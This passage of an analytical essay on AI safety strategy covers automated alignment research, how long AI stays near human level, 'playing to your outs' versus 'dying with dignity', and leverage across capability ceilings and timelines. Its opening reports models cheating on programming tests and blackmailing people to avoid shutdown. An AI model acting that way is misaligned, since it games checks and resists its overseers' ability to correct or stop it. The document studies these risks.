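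Leike was nervous in early 2025 because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were lying and cheating on programming tests, and most were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. By the autumn, fairly simple additions to Anthropic's training had reduced behaviour such as blackmail to nearly zero in its tests. He concedes that this was alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. His team had made little progress on tasks with no clear measure of success, such as judging which research ideas are promising. He also admits it would be easy to train an equally capable model to be malicious.

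A commenter raised a more serious problem with Leike's plan, which is that thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. With copies of one model, subtle misjudgements could affect every experiment without anyone noticing. Using models from several companies would help only if they didn't share blind spots.

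Hubinger calls automated alignment research a very good plan but still wants people to work on the hard parts themselves. The AI doing the research has to be aligned first, which may require solving some of those hard parts, and people can't judge its work on problems they have never studied. Yudkowsky objects that whatever the AI researchers come up with will still face its first real test when failure is fatal. That is true, but their work could help people prepare much better for that test. Martin adds that an alignment method doesn't have to work on arbitrarily powerful AI. It may be enough to align an AI that can then reduce the remaining danger, for instance by finding the next method.

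### How long would it last?

People will have time to make mistakes and correct them if AI stays near the human level for ten years, but not if it stays there for a few weeks. In the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project imagined a period of about a year, with AI going from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had been running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the same transition would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029.

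Since then, evidence has pointed to a shorter period. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. But the calculation relies on a rough estimate by METR, which wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as its historical rate.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more direct view of one company's work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), these are the shares of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without human help:

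| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A doubling in seven months is very fast, but the agents still needed help with more than half of these tasks, none of which would take a person longer than a working day. So OpenAI couldn't have replaced its researchers in October, though at this rate it might be able to before long.

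AI could speed up alignment research too, but the danger is that it will speed it up less than the work of building more capable AI. Suppose that building a vastly superhuman AI and learning to align it would each take two years at today's pace. If AI does 95% of the building work and 80% of the alignment work ten times as fast, and people do the rest at normal speed, building the AI takes three and a half months and learning to align it takes almost seven. Alignment then finishes about three months after the AI is built, instead of at the same time, because more of the alignment work depends on people.

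Leike hopes the parts that need human judgement will take little time, while Hubinger expects them to need a lot of human involvement. Laws and treaties would probably speed up least. So the human-level period could be too short even if alignment is only moderately hard. The pace of automation in 2026 makes this look more likely than it did a year ago.

### Other ways to change the outcome

Someone who has lost hope in alignment research may still see other things worth doing. Yudkowsky's own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had spent years on technical research, but by late 2020 its leaders thought their latest programme had largely failed. In 2023, the year after Yudkowsky wrote about helping humanity to "die with dignity", MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities, ahead of research.

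MIRI gave two reasons. It had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on *Time*'s website for a week, and the majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking each guest for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan. One staff member disagreed and argued that research was still what MIRI did best. A reader worried that MIRI would have little political influence and would discourage people from technical work that might have helped.

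MIRI wants governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans or, failing that, to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt it later. Others want something less drastic. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to slow down voluntarily and safety rules to be mandatory. Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that if only the leading developers held back, others would eventually catch up. But even a temporary pause could help a lot if it were well-timed. If AI would otherwise spend one year near the human level, a one-year pause at that point would double the time for alignment research.

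### How sure of hopelessness must a planner be?

Few people can be certain whether a high-ceiling world is winnable. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 50% chance that it is hopeless, with a 0.1% chance of survival, and a 50% chance that it is contestable, with a 40% chance of survival. The slope of the success curve is about 0.001 in the first case and 0.24 in the second, so it averages 0.1205. Multiplying this by the planner's 20% credence in a high ceiling gives a leverage of 0.0241, slightly more than the low-ceiling world's 0.0233.

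| Chance that a high-ceiling world is hopeless | Overall survival under a high ceiling | High-ceiling leverage | High-ceiling share of leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.0480 | 67% |
| 25% | 30% | 0.0360 | 61% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.0241 | 51% |
| 75% | 10% | 0.0121 | 34% |
| 90% | 4% | 0.0050 | 18% |

The two worlds have equal leverage when the chance that high-ceiling worlds are hopeless is about 52%, so a supporter of the leverage argument has to think hopelessness is more likely than not. Yudkowsky clearly thinks it is. In 2023, Karnofsky thought each of the main arguments for hopelessness was less than 50% likely to be right, though the chance that at least one is right could be higher.

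The 52% threshold depends on the other numbers in the example. If survival in the contestable case is 20% instead of 40%, the threshold falls to 27%. If the planner's credence in a high ceiling is 50%, the threshold rises to 88%. If that credence is 10%, actions have more leverage in the low-ceiling world even with no chance of hopelessness.

This calculation covers only work that makes survival a bit more likely within each kind of world. Some actions might turn a hopeless world into a contestable one, for example by lengthening the human-level period. Suppose they cut the chance of hopelessness from 50% to 20%. Survival would rise from 0.1% to 40% in the worlds that became contestable, so total risk would fall by 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.399, or about 2.4 percentage points. That is as much as the planner would gain by removing all the risk from the low-ceiling world, though nobody knows whether any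 action could have such a large effect.

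## What does "playing to your outs" recommend, and how can it go wrong?

People who think humanity will probably lose control of AI still have to decide what to work on. One popular piece of advice comes from card games. An *out* is a card or event that a losing player needs in order to win, and *playing to your outs* means planning as though it will come.

### A worked hand

A famous example comes from a 2006 Honolulu tournament for *Magic: The Gathering*, a game in which two players try to reduce each other's life total to zero. Jim Davis recounts in *Playing From Behind* that Craig Jones was in the deciding game of his semifinal with six life, one creature on the table and one card in hand, a damage spell called Char. His opponent had seven life and a stronger position.

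The obvious move was to destroy an enemy creature with Char. That would have left Jones on three life, and to win he would have needed to draw another damage spell to stay alive and then a good creature, while his opponent drew nothing useful for several turns. Instead, he let the opponent's attack through, which also put him on three life, and aimed Char at the opponent, who fell from seven to three. Char also hurts its caster, so Jones dropped to one. He needed his next card to be Lightning Helix, which deals three damage. He had less than a 10% chance of drawing it, but he did, and he won.

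Davis thinks the play would have been right even if Jones had missed, because the safer-looking move needed more luck.

*Playing Ahead Playing Behind* (2015), an article from the game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, explains when a player gives up nothing by playing to an out. Suppose the only card that could save a losing player is one that clears the table of creatures.

| | The card doesn't come | The card comes |
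|---|---|---|
| Play normally | Lose | Probably lose |
| Play for the card | Lose | Probably win |

Playing for the card is never worse here, however unlikely the card is, but only because normal play is certain to lose without it. Suppose the card comes 10% of the time, and when it does, having played for it raises the chance of winning from 30% to 70%. The gain in those games adds four percentage points to the overall chance of winning. If normal play would win more than about 4.4% of the games in which the card doesn't come, playing for it is a mistake. So a player who slightly underestimates the chance of winning without the card can lower their overall chance by playing for it.

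Some positions have no outs. Star City Games' *Winning Games You've Lost* describes a player who will die in two turns, draws one card per turn, and needs three more damage spells. Even perfect luck isn't enough, so the player should concede. If a losing player can't tell what the outs are, Wizards of the Coast recommends keeping the game complicated, because that gives the opponent more chances to make a mistake.

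### Dying with dignity

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment and should aim to die with slightly more dignity. By dignity he meant having made a serious effort. If researchers warn an AI company that its model may be planning to deceive people, and the managers find reasons to go ahead anyway, humanity dies with more dignity than if nobody had checked for deception.

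He thought that if humanity survived, it would be because his picture of the problem was wrong in some helpful way that nobody had predicted. He also thought people could use such a surprise only if they had already done a lot of sensible work, so he wasn't telling them to stop trying.

The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish replied to Yudkowsky's post in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, taking the term from *Magic*. He took Yudkowsky's post as more than an April Fool's joke because he had heard him say much the same on other days. For the sake of argument, he accepted that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should do whatever most improves its odds. He thought his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's and that only the mindset differed.

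The mindset mattered to Ladish because "dying with dignity" made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. A good *Magic* player, by contrast, stays alert until the game is over, even knowing it is probably lost. Ladish worried that pessimism was discouraging people from looking for good plans, and mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing that every plan would fail. He also wrote that playing to your outs might mean spending most of your time searching for them, such as new alignment methods, talented researchers or policies that would give people more time.

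Which phrase works better probably depends on the person. One commenter on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* had needed time to mourn but didn't want to feel that way every hour at work. Another preferred Yudkowsky's phrase, arguing that people who have already faced the likelihood of death may be less likely to panic when a chance appears.

### Progress in log-odds

Yudkowsky proposed measuring dignity in *log-odds* of survival, the logarithm of the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction:

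ln(S / (1 − S))

On this scale the S-shaped success curve becomes a straight line, so each unit of effort adds the same amount of log-odds wherever humanity starts. One unit raises the probability of survival from 0.1% to 0.27%, or from 50% to 73%. The second increase adds about 135 times as much probability as the first.

This seems to undermine the leverage argument, because if effort adds the same dignity in every world, there is no obvious reason to prefer worlds where the odds are about even. But whether it undermines the argument depends on when the planner takes the logarithm.

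A planner could calculate log-odds separately for each kind of world and then average them, which would weight each world only by its credence. In the two-world example, the high-ceiling world would get 20% of the weight whether survival there was 40% or 0.1%, even though its share of the leverage is 67% in the first case and under 1% in the second.

The other way is to calculate the overall chance of survival first and then convert it to log-odds. Anything that raises the overall chance also raises its log-odds, so both measures rank projects in the same order, and the leverage argument is unaffected. This is the natural reading of Yudkowsky's definition, which refers to humanity's odds of survival. It is also the right method for anyone who wants humanity to survive.

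Averaging log-odds can lead a planner to choose the plan with the lower chance of survival. Suppose one plan gives a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give 0.1% or 1%. The second plan is better, with an average of 0.55%. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32%, so a planner who averaged log-odds would reject it.

Log-odds are most useful for staying motivated and for comparing plans that all look hopeless. A commenter who defended Yudkowsky's wording said people may see a 0% chance of survival with every plan and still be able to tell which is more dignified. The commenter compared this to tidying a program when you don't know where the bugs are.

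Log-odds also make it easier to see how small contributions add up. If the probability of survival starts at 0.1% and seven projects each add one unit to the log-odds, it rises to 52%. Any one of these projects alone would add only 0.17 percentage points, but adding it to the other six raises survival from 29% to 52%. So a project's value in a nearly hopeless world depends heavily on how much other people are likely to achieve. Someone allocating a whole field's effort should consider all seven together. Yudkowsky accepted that enough contributions could in principle save humanity, but he expected only a few, and he expected further bad news to outweigh them.

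### Acting on an assumption without believing it

Jones planned for drawing Lightning Helix, but he would have been foolish to bet his house on it. AI safety planners also need to distinguish between planning for an outcome and expecting it, because they use their beliefs for more than one decision.

Suppose the planner from the two-world example works on safety measures for a low-ceiling world, which has 71% of the leverage. Assuming a low ceiling is a reasonable way to choose a project. But if an AI company asks the planner whether it is safe to train a much more powerful model, the planner has to use the original 20% credence in a high ceiling, because assuming a low ceiling could lead them to approve a dangerous model.

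Over time, the planner can easily forget the difference. If their credence in a high ceiling drifted from 20% to 5% without new evidence, their estimate of the total risk would fall from 21.4% to 7.6%. The high-ceiling share of the leverage would fall from 29% to 8%, which would seem to confirm that they chose the right project.

Beliefs also affect how much to sacrifice. Another commenter pointed out that a drastic action might be worth a lot of pain if it improved our chances by 2%, but not if it improved them by 0.02%. Someone who thinks only about winning may not consider how much the action would help.

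### Comfortable improbabilities

Yudkowsky warned that people tend to pick a *comfortable improbability*, an unlikely assumption that makes their situation bearable. They meet an unpleasant fact, decide that they are doomed if it is true, and plan as if it were false. Then they do the same with the next one. He thought a person could bet everything on an improbable assumption only once, even if the argument for doing so were sound.

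He had made the same point in a 2017 dialogue about drone security that MIRI published. In it, Amber suggests assuming that everything Coral has told her is false, since she can't win otherwise. Coral asks whether she says this often, and Amber replies that she says it whenever winning starts to look unlikely enough.

If a plan relies on three independent assumptions, each 30% likely, all three hold in 2.7% of worlds (0.3³). A fourth assumption at 30% would reduce that to 0.8%. Even if the three assumptions were each 70% likely, they would all hold in only 34% of worlds.

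Ladish accepted that his framing could encourage this, but he distinguished comfortable improbabilities from things that must work for humanity to survive. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thought it was fine to work on one of them even if the others seemed unlikely.

The two cases can look identical to the person making the plan. Suppose again that a plan rests on three assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true. If survival requires all three, humanity can win in only 2.7% of worlds, and the plan covers every one of them. If survival requires only the first, humanity can win in 30% of worlds, but the plan covers less than a tenth of those, because it also relies on two unnecessary assumptions that made it easier to write.

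People don't seem to be good at noticing when they do this. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* describes an exercise in which three junior alignment researchers each had to plan a complete solution to a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* before making a move. Each decided that the level was basically impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and then gave that assumption about a 70% chance of being true. They each tried three times with different assumptions, and all nine were false. If 70% had been right every time, the chance of nine misses would have been about 1 in 50,000.

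This was an informal test of three people on puzzles designed to be counterintuitive. A later group that included more experienced people did better. One of them found the right plan on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate.

The researchers' reasoning made some sense. Someone had designed the level to be solvable, so if it was impossible without the assumption, the assumption had to be true. But they wrongly thought they had ruled out every other solution. The inference is weaker still in AI safety, because nobody has promised that there is a solution.

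### Is a low ceiling an out?

For someone who thinks a high-ceiling world is nearly hopeless, a low ceiling is an out in the card player's sense. Nobody can choose where the ceiling is, but people can prepare to do well if it turns out to be low. Believing in a low ceiling is also comforting, because it means familiar precautions might work and nobody has to solve the hardest version of alignment.

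Whether a low ceiling is improbable depends on the planner's credence. A planner with 80% credence in a low ceiling, as in the two-world example, expects one. If the credence is only 10%, a low ceiling is unlikely, and a plan that assumes one has at most a 10% chance of fitting the actual world, even before it makes any other assumptions.

The bigger danger is that people add more assumptions. A plan might assume that the ceiling is low, that progress will be slow and that alignment will be easy. If each assumption is 30% likely and they are independent, the plan fits 2.7% of worlds. They might well be related, though. If a low ceiling made each of the other two 60% likely, and those two were otherwise unrelated, the plan would still fit only about 11% of worlds (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6).

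A plan like that also achieves little in the worlds it fits, because humanity will probably avoid a takeover without much help if AI is weak, slow to improve and easy to align. A world is useful as an out only if preparing for it changes how it turns out. So people preparing for a low ceiling should concentrate on the ways such a world could still go badly wrong, such as coups, engineered pandemics and takeover by very many human-level AIs.

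### Objections to playing to your outs

Ladish's critics mostly worried about how people would use the phrase. One commenter objected that *Magic* players can often work out their outs, while in real life you don't know which of your ideas would work or how many possibilities you have missed. People who play to the outs they can think of may ruin others without noticing. Someone else argued that if the advice amounts to learning more about the situation, it would be better to say that without the card game metaphor.

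Ladish agreed that outs are very hard to find and admitted that he didn't know of any. But he thought people had the same problem when trying to increase dignity, and that in most worlds where humanity wins, some people will have found outs and played to them. In the meantime, he was working on things that an out might require. This is a good answer for work that would be useful in many futures, but it doesn't help someone considering an expensive or irreversible step that makes sense only if one particular idea is right.

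Another critic imagined a hundred people without shared leadership, each playing to their own outs, and expected them to work at cross-purposes. For example, someone counting on a treaty to halt AI might want to alarm the public about every AI company, while someone counting on the most careful company to stay ahead might want to help it raise money, and each could undo the other's work. Having a variety of plans is good when nobody knows which will succeed, but only if the plans don't interfere with each other. Ladish's reply addressed a different worry, wishful thinking. He thought the shortage of people trying to come up with good plans was a bigger problem than people coming up with dangerous ones.

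The most serious objection was that desperate people can justify almost anything. Ladish wrote that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work, and that playing to your outs does not justify carrying out a bad plan. A critic answered that doing huge damage is much easier than solving the problem, so the harm done by a few people who misread the message could outweigh the good done by many who understood it. Ladish called this a legitimate concern, but said that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at executing them, and cited Aum Shinrikyo. That reply was fairly reassuring in 2022, but it is less so if AI makes such groups more competent, as Nielsen fears.

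*Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality* gives a better reason for restraint. People who expect to lose are tempted to gamble, since only luck can save them. But if you think everything is doomed, your best out may be that you are wrong, and in that case it would be especially bad for mistaken people to take big risks on their own.

Suppose you are 90% sure that the chance of survival is 0.1%, but think there is a 10% chance that you are wrong and it is really 50%. A drastic action would triple the chance of survival in the first case, to 0.3%, and reduce it from 50% to 45% in the second. The expected gain is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18 percentage points, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 5, or 0.5 points. The action therefore lowers the overall chance of survival, even though it helps in the situation you are 90% sure you are in.

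Yudkowsky also opposed desperate schemes, which he thought were usually harmful and took resources away from people who were still dealing with the world as it is. He claimed that in a field this untested, a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working really has none. That is an impression rather than a measurement, and taking it literally would mean abandoning almost every plan, but the puzzle exercise suggests that it is sensible to lower such estimates by a large amount.

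### Telling an out from wishful thinking

It helps to write down how likely an assumption is before working out whether the plan needs it. Some of the puzzle players said they wouldn't normally have thought their assumption very likely, but gave it 70% because they could see no other way to win. A planner who put the probability of a low ceiling at 30% last year and puts it at 70% now should be able to point to the evidence that changed their mind.

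Planners should also keep a list of their assumptions and multiply the probabilities, allowing for any that tend to be true together. Yudkowsky noticed that people who argue from such assumptions usually don't count how often they have done it. For each assumption, planners can then apply Ladish's distinction and ask whether every route to survival needs it or only their own plan does. If only their plan needs it, they should look for a version that works without it.

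The harm done by a false assumption depends on what people do because of it. In the example from Wizards of the Coast, the player who prepares for a card that never comes is no worse off, because the game was lost anyway. Research into how to detect deception in AI is a bit like this, since it is unlikely to do much harm if the ceiling turns out to be high. But persuading governments that they can safely leave AI companies alone because the ceiling is low could make a high-ceiling world even more dangerous.

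The puzzle players found out within minutes that they were wrong, which is a big advantage over AI safety planners. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* recommends asking what you would do if your core assumptions failed, and turning your doubts into predictions you can check. Someone relying on a low ceiling could say now which results would make them change plans. AI has already beaten the best human results on some mathematical problems, such as matrix multiplication, so they might choose a field where experiments are slow and expensive, such as drug discovery. They could decide in advance how far ahead of the best human teams AI would have to get in that field before they moved their effort elsewhere.

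## Has anyone estimated leverage across possible worlds?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate comparing leverage in high-ceiling and low-ceiling worlds. The closest work compares worlds by when advanced AI arrives. Other work compares them by different features. For example, Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts worlds by how much political will there is to reduce the danger. His estimates of takeover risk run from 7% to 75%, and he would put most effort into the third and fourth of his five cases.

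### One success multiplies another

The estimates by arrival date depend on how good the future would be if humanity avoided a takeover. In a small example, the researcher Eric Neyman puts the chance of no AI takeover at 75%, and the chance that the future then goes extremely well at 20%, so the chance of both is 15%. Raising the first number by one percentage point adds 0.2 points to the 15%, while raising the second by one point adds 0.75, almost four times as much. Neyman thinks people underrate work to improve the future if there is no takeover.

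He also notes that someone who puts the chance of takeover at 90% would probably disagree, because for that person a point added to the first number is still worth 0.2 points, but a point added to the second is worth only 0.1. A critic argued that people disagree much more about what makes a future extremely good than about which disasters to avoid. That makes the second number harder to use as a shared measure.

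*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) puts the idea into a formula. Let P be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript b marks their values without some action, and x their values with it. The action's total effect is then

ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the value of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the value of making the surviving future better. The two can conflict. In one of the article's examples, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would make the future 5% less valuable by locking in authoritarian control. The first term is +0.01 and the second is −0.05, so the world would be worse off overall.

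### Forethought's estimates by arrival date

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, uses the same split to compare scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, an American company probably automates AI research first, capabilities then rise very quickly, and governments have hardly prepared. In the 2035 scenario, AI at roughly the early-2026 level has had a decade to spread through society, and China might be in the lead. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower.

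Taylor and MacAskill use "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a strategy if a given scenario is the actual one, before multiplying by the scenario's probability. For work against takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk times the value of the future without a takeover. They each made their own estimate of that value by multiplying four probabilities. In the table, Taylor's figure comes first in each cell and MacAskill's second, and each probability assumes that everything above it has gone well.

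| If there is no AI takeover, the chance that | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe ruins the future | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Those values survive reflection and bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
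| Resulting value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

In the first row, for 2027, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, and the United States an 85% chance. Extreme concentration of power is about 50% likely if China gets that lead and about 22% likely if the United States does, so the total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%. By 2035, the risk if the United States leads falls to 10% because the world is better prepared, but China's chance of leading rises to 30%, so the total falls only to about 20%.

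The future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one on Taylor's numbers, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. So, setting aside how likely each scenario is, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should aim at 2027 only if they could cut it by at least 1.29 points there (or 1.54 on MacAskill's numbers).

Taylor and MacAskill disagree almost fivefold about how good the future will be, mainly because MacAskill is much more pessimistic about values. This matters little for comparing dates, which depends only on the ratios between them. A bigger concern is that most of 2035's advantage comes from the last two probabilities, since Taylor calls several of her inputs "illegible guesses" and MacAskill is especially unsure about the last probability. Taylor's four probabilities in the 2045 column also multiply to 0.16, not 0.14,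 and correcting this small error would lower her advantage for 2035 over 2045 from 1.93 times to about 1.75.

Forethought warns that the shortest timeline could easily have ranked first with a slightly different model, or if the exercise had been done on another day. Taylor and MacAskill had expected longer timelines to have better futures, but changed their minds after thinking about China. They consider the concept more important than the numbers.

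Their advice depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately should probably focus on shorter timelines, where skilled people are scarce and each can plausibly beat the 29–54% threshold. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. A longer wait gives new organisations time to grow and might allow funders to hire large numbers of AI researchers. Resources can also grow. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six. The impact wouldn't grow as much, because governments and other donors would also be spending more by then.

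For people trying to improve the future after a takeover has been avoided, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on the longest timelines. Humanity is more likely to survive to benefit from their work on those timelines, and it isn't clear whether the work would be easier or harder.

### A grant-maker's multipliers

*Timelines to what?*, by Coefficient Giving (the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy), assigns numbers to leverage. It starts with Ryan Greenblatt's rough view of when the most important decisions about AI will happen, then counts work as three times as effective in worlds where those decisions come before 2029 and a third as effective in worlds where they come after 2036.

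| When the decisions happen | Share of importance | Multiplier | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

The multipliers change the share for the period before 2029 from the smallest to the largest. They can also reverse a career decision. Suppose a master's degree would take up 2027 and 2028 and make someone 40% more effective until 2036. With the unadjusted shares, the degree is slightly better, scoring 63 (1.4 × 45) against 60 for working throughout. With the adjusted shares, it is worse, scoring 61 against 87.

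The arguments for the multipliers are that fewer people are working on the problem now, and that these people know which companies and techniques to target. But the figures come from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question, and Coefficient Giving says they may be totally wrong. If we read the threefold multiplier as a ratio of risk reductions, it is well above Forethought's threshold of 1.29 to 1.54, and early worlds would still have about twice the leverage after allowing for their less valuable futures.

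### Firefighting and outs

Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* (2026) lists reasons for focusing on shorter or longer timelines, and two of them closely match the arguments about ceilings. He calls the first *firefighting*. Someone who thinks doom is unlikely probably thinks that most of the danger comes from AI arriving unusually soon. For example, half of their doomed worlds might fall within the earliest fifth of possible arrival dates. If they mainly want to prevent catastrophe, they should focus on those early dates. This is the risk-concentration argument with early arrival in place of a high ceiling.

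The second is playing to your outs. Someone who thinks doom is very likely may also think that humanity survives mostly in worlds where AI arrives late, so preparing for late arrival could achieve more. Delaney cites the logistic success curve, which supports focusing on the riskiest worlds only if survival there is reasonably likely.

Some of his other reasons apply to ceilings better than others. He thinks we can plan better for short timelines because we know more about how AI will be built, and something similar is true of a low ceiling, since AI there would be more like today's. He also points out that junior people will have more influence if AI arrives late, and that some treaties and movements take many years to build, but these are reasons to prepare for a late arrival whether the ceiling is high or low.

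Delaney finds the case for shorter timelines a bit stronger overall and suggests planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which a person thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. He didn't calculate that percentile. He also thinks people should specialise even if they all agree about the probabilities, with staff at AI companies focusing on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones.

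### Applying the method to ceilings

It would be a mistake to relabel Forethought's 2027 scenario "high ceiling" and keep the numbers. The main thing that lowers the value of the 2045 future, for example, is China's greater influence, which depends on the date and not on how capable AI can get. The structure does carry over. For work that makes catastrophe less likely, the expected benefit in each kind of world is

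credence × reduction in risk × value of the future if catastrophe is avoided

Forecasters rarely estimate the ceiling directly, so planners have to supply their own credence in each world. Estimates of how much an action would reduce risk in each world are also missing. The slope of the success curve is a rough substitute, but even Forethought doesn't estimate the reduction for its own scenarios. It only calculates how much the reduction would have to differ between scenarios to change the answer.

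Leverage depends partly on who else would do the work. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, Buck Shlegeris argues that if AI improves suddenly, the danger won't become much more obvious beforehand, so people already worried about it will do most of the alignment research. If AI improves gradually, many of the problems will appear first in less dangerous systems, which would give other people reason to work on them. The same might happen under a low ceiling. Leverage also varies by project. A reader of Delaney's post suggested a table with projects as rows, timelines as columns and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. A similar table for ceilings would be useful even if the entries were only "high", "medium" and "low".

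To estimate the value of the future, a planner could go through Forethought's four probabilities again. Extreme concentration of power looks more likely under a high ceiling, because whoever leads could get much further ahead. Other catastrophes may be worse under a low ceiling. Forethought suggests that the years before superintelligence carry an unusually high annual risk of engineered pandemics and war. Superintelligence might help end that risk, but in a low-ceiling world it never arrives. An extra risk of 0.1% a year would add up to about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. A high ceiling could improve or worsen people's values, since vastly superhuman AI might help them think better about ethics or manipulate them more effectively.

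If the planner already counts dictatorship as a catastrophe, they should leave it out of this factor, or they will count it twice.

Forethought's model has a fifth term, the chance of reaching a near-best future if everything else goes well. Taylor and MacAskill had no strong view on how this chance varied with the date, so they set it to 1 in every scenario. Setting it to 1 won't work for ceilings, because a high ceiling might change both the chance of reaching the best possible future and how good that future is.

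Suppose the planner with a 20% credence in a high ceiling has a budget that could cut the risk by half a percentage point in the high-ceiling world, or by a full point in the low-ceiling one. Setting the value of the low-ceiling future at 1 gives these results:

| Value of the high-ceiling future | Benefit of high-ceiling work | Benefit of low-ceiling work | Better target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.8 | Low ceiling, by 16 times |
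| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Low ceiling, by 8 times |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Equal |
| 40 | 4 | 0.8 | High ceiling, by 5 times |

So the work that reduces risk less is the better choice if the future it protects is more than eight times as valuable.

There are arguments for putting that ratio above 1 and for putting it below 1. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) considers worlds where AI could get far more ability out of each unit of computation than it does now, which is close to the idea of a high ceiling. Takeover would be more likely in those worlds because dangerous capabilities would arrive faster, but each unit of computation could also produce more value. Preventing a takeover would therefore probably save one of the more valuable worlds.

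The opposing argument is that dangerous worlds tend to be badly run, so saving them is worth less. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best possible, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If someone averts a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they are in the badly run world. The future they save is therefore worth only 1.9% of the best possible in expectation, about a fifth of the 10% average across the two worlds. Forethought finds this argument stronger on balance but calls the question debatable. The argument seems weaker when applied to ceilings, because a world where AI can become very capable can be dangerous however well people run it. Trammell's *Which world gets saved* (2018) had already made the general point that the value of averting a catastrophe depends on which world it would have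 struck. He reports that MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord both told him they hadn't thought of it.

The ratio also depends on ethics. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people at any time, with little suffering and a healthy Earth. Intuitively, this utopia for certain is at least as good as a 0.1% chance of any better future, with extinction otherwise. Taken at face value, that means no future is worth more than 1,000 times as much as the utopia. If a low-ceiling world could become something like this utopia, the ratio might be close to 1. But the article doesn't treat such intuitions as decisive, and someone who thinks value keeps rising with the number of happy lives could defend a far higher ratio.

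To value work that improves the future without making catastrophe less likely, the planner multiplies the credence in each scenario by the chance of survival and the size of the improvement. With the original survival chances, the first two factors multiply to 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 under a high ceiling and 0.8 × 0.97 = 0.776 under a low one. For the work to be equally valuable under both, the improvement would have to be about 78 times as large under a high ceiling, or about 10 times if survival there were 40%. Nobody has estimated the size of the improvement under either ceiling.

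## Does effort have to choose one kind of world?

If one kind of world offers more leverage, the next unit of effort should go there, but not necessarily all effort, because the first million dollars spent on a problem usually achieves more than the hundredth. Some work also helps under either ceiling, and people have some influence over how capable AI becomes. Anyone who distrusts the probabilities might also prefer a decision method that doesn't use them.

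### Splitting a budget

Suppose returns follow a square root, so that four times the effort achieves twice as much. Let H and L be the leverage figures for the high-ceiling and low-ceiling worlds, and let x be the share of effort that goes to the high-ceiling one. The total benefit is then proportional to

H√x + L√(1 − x)

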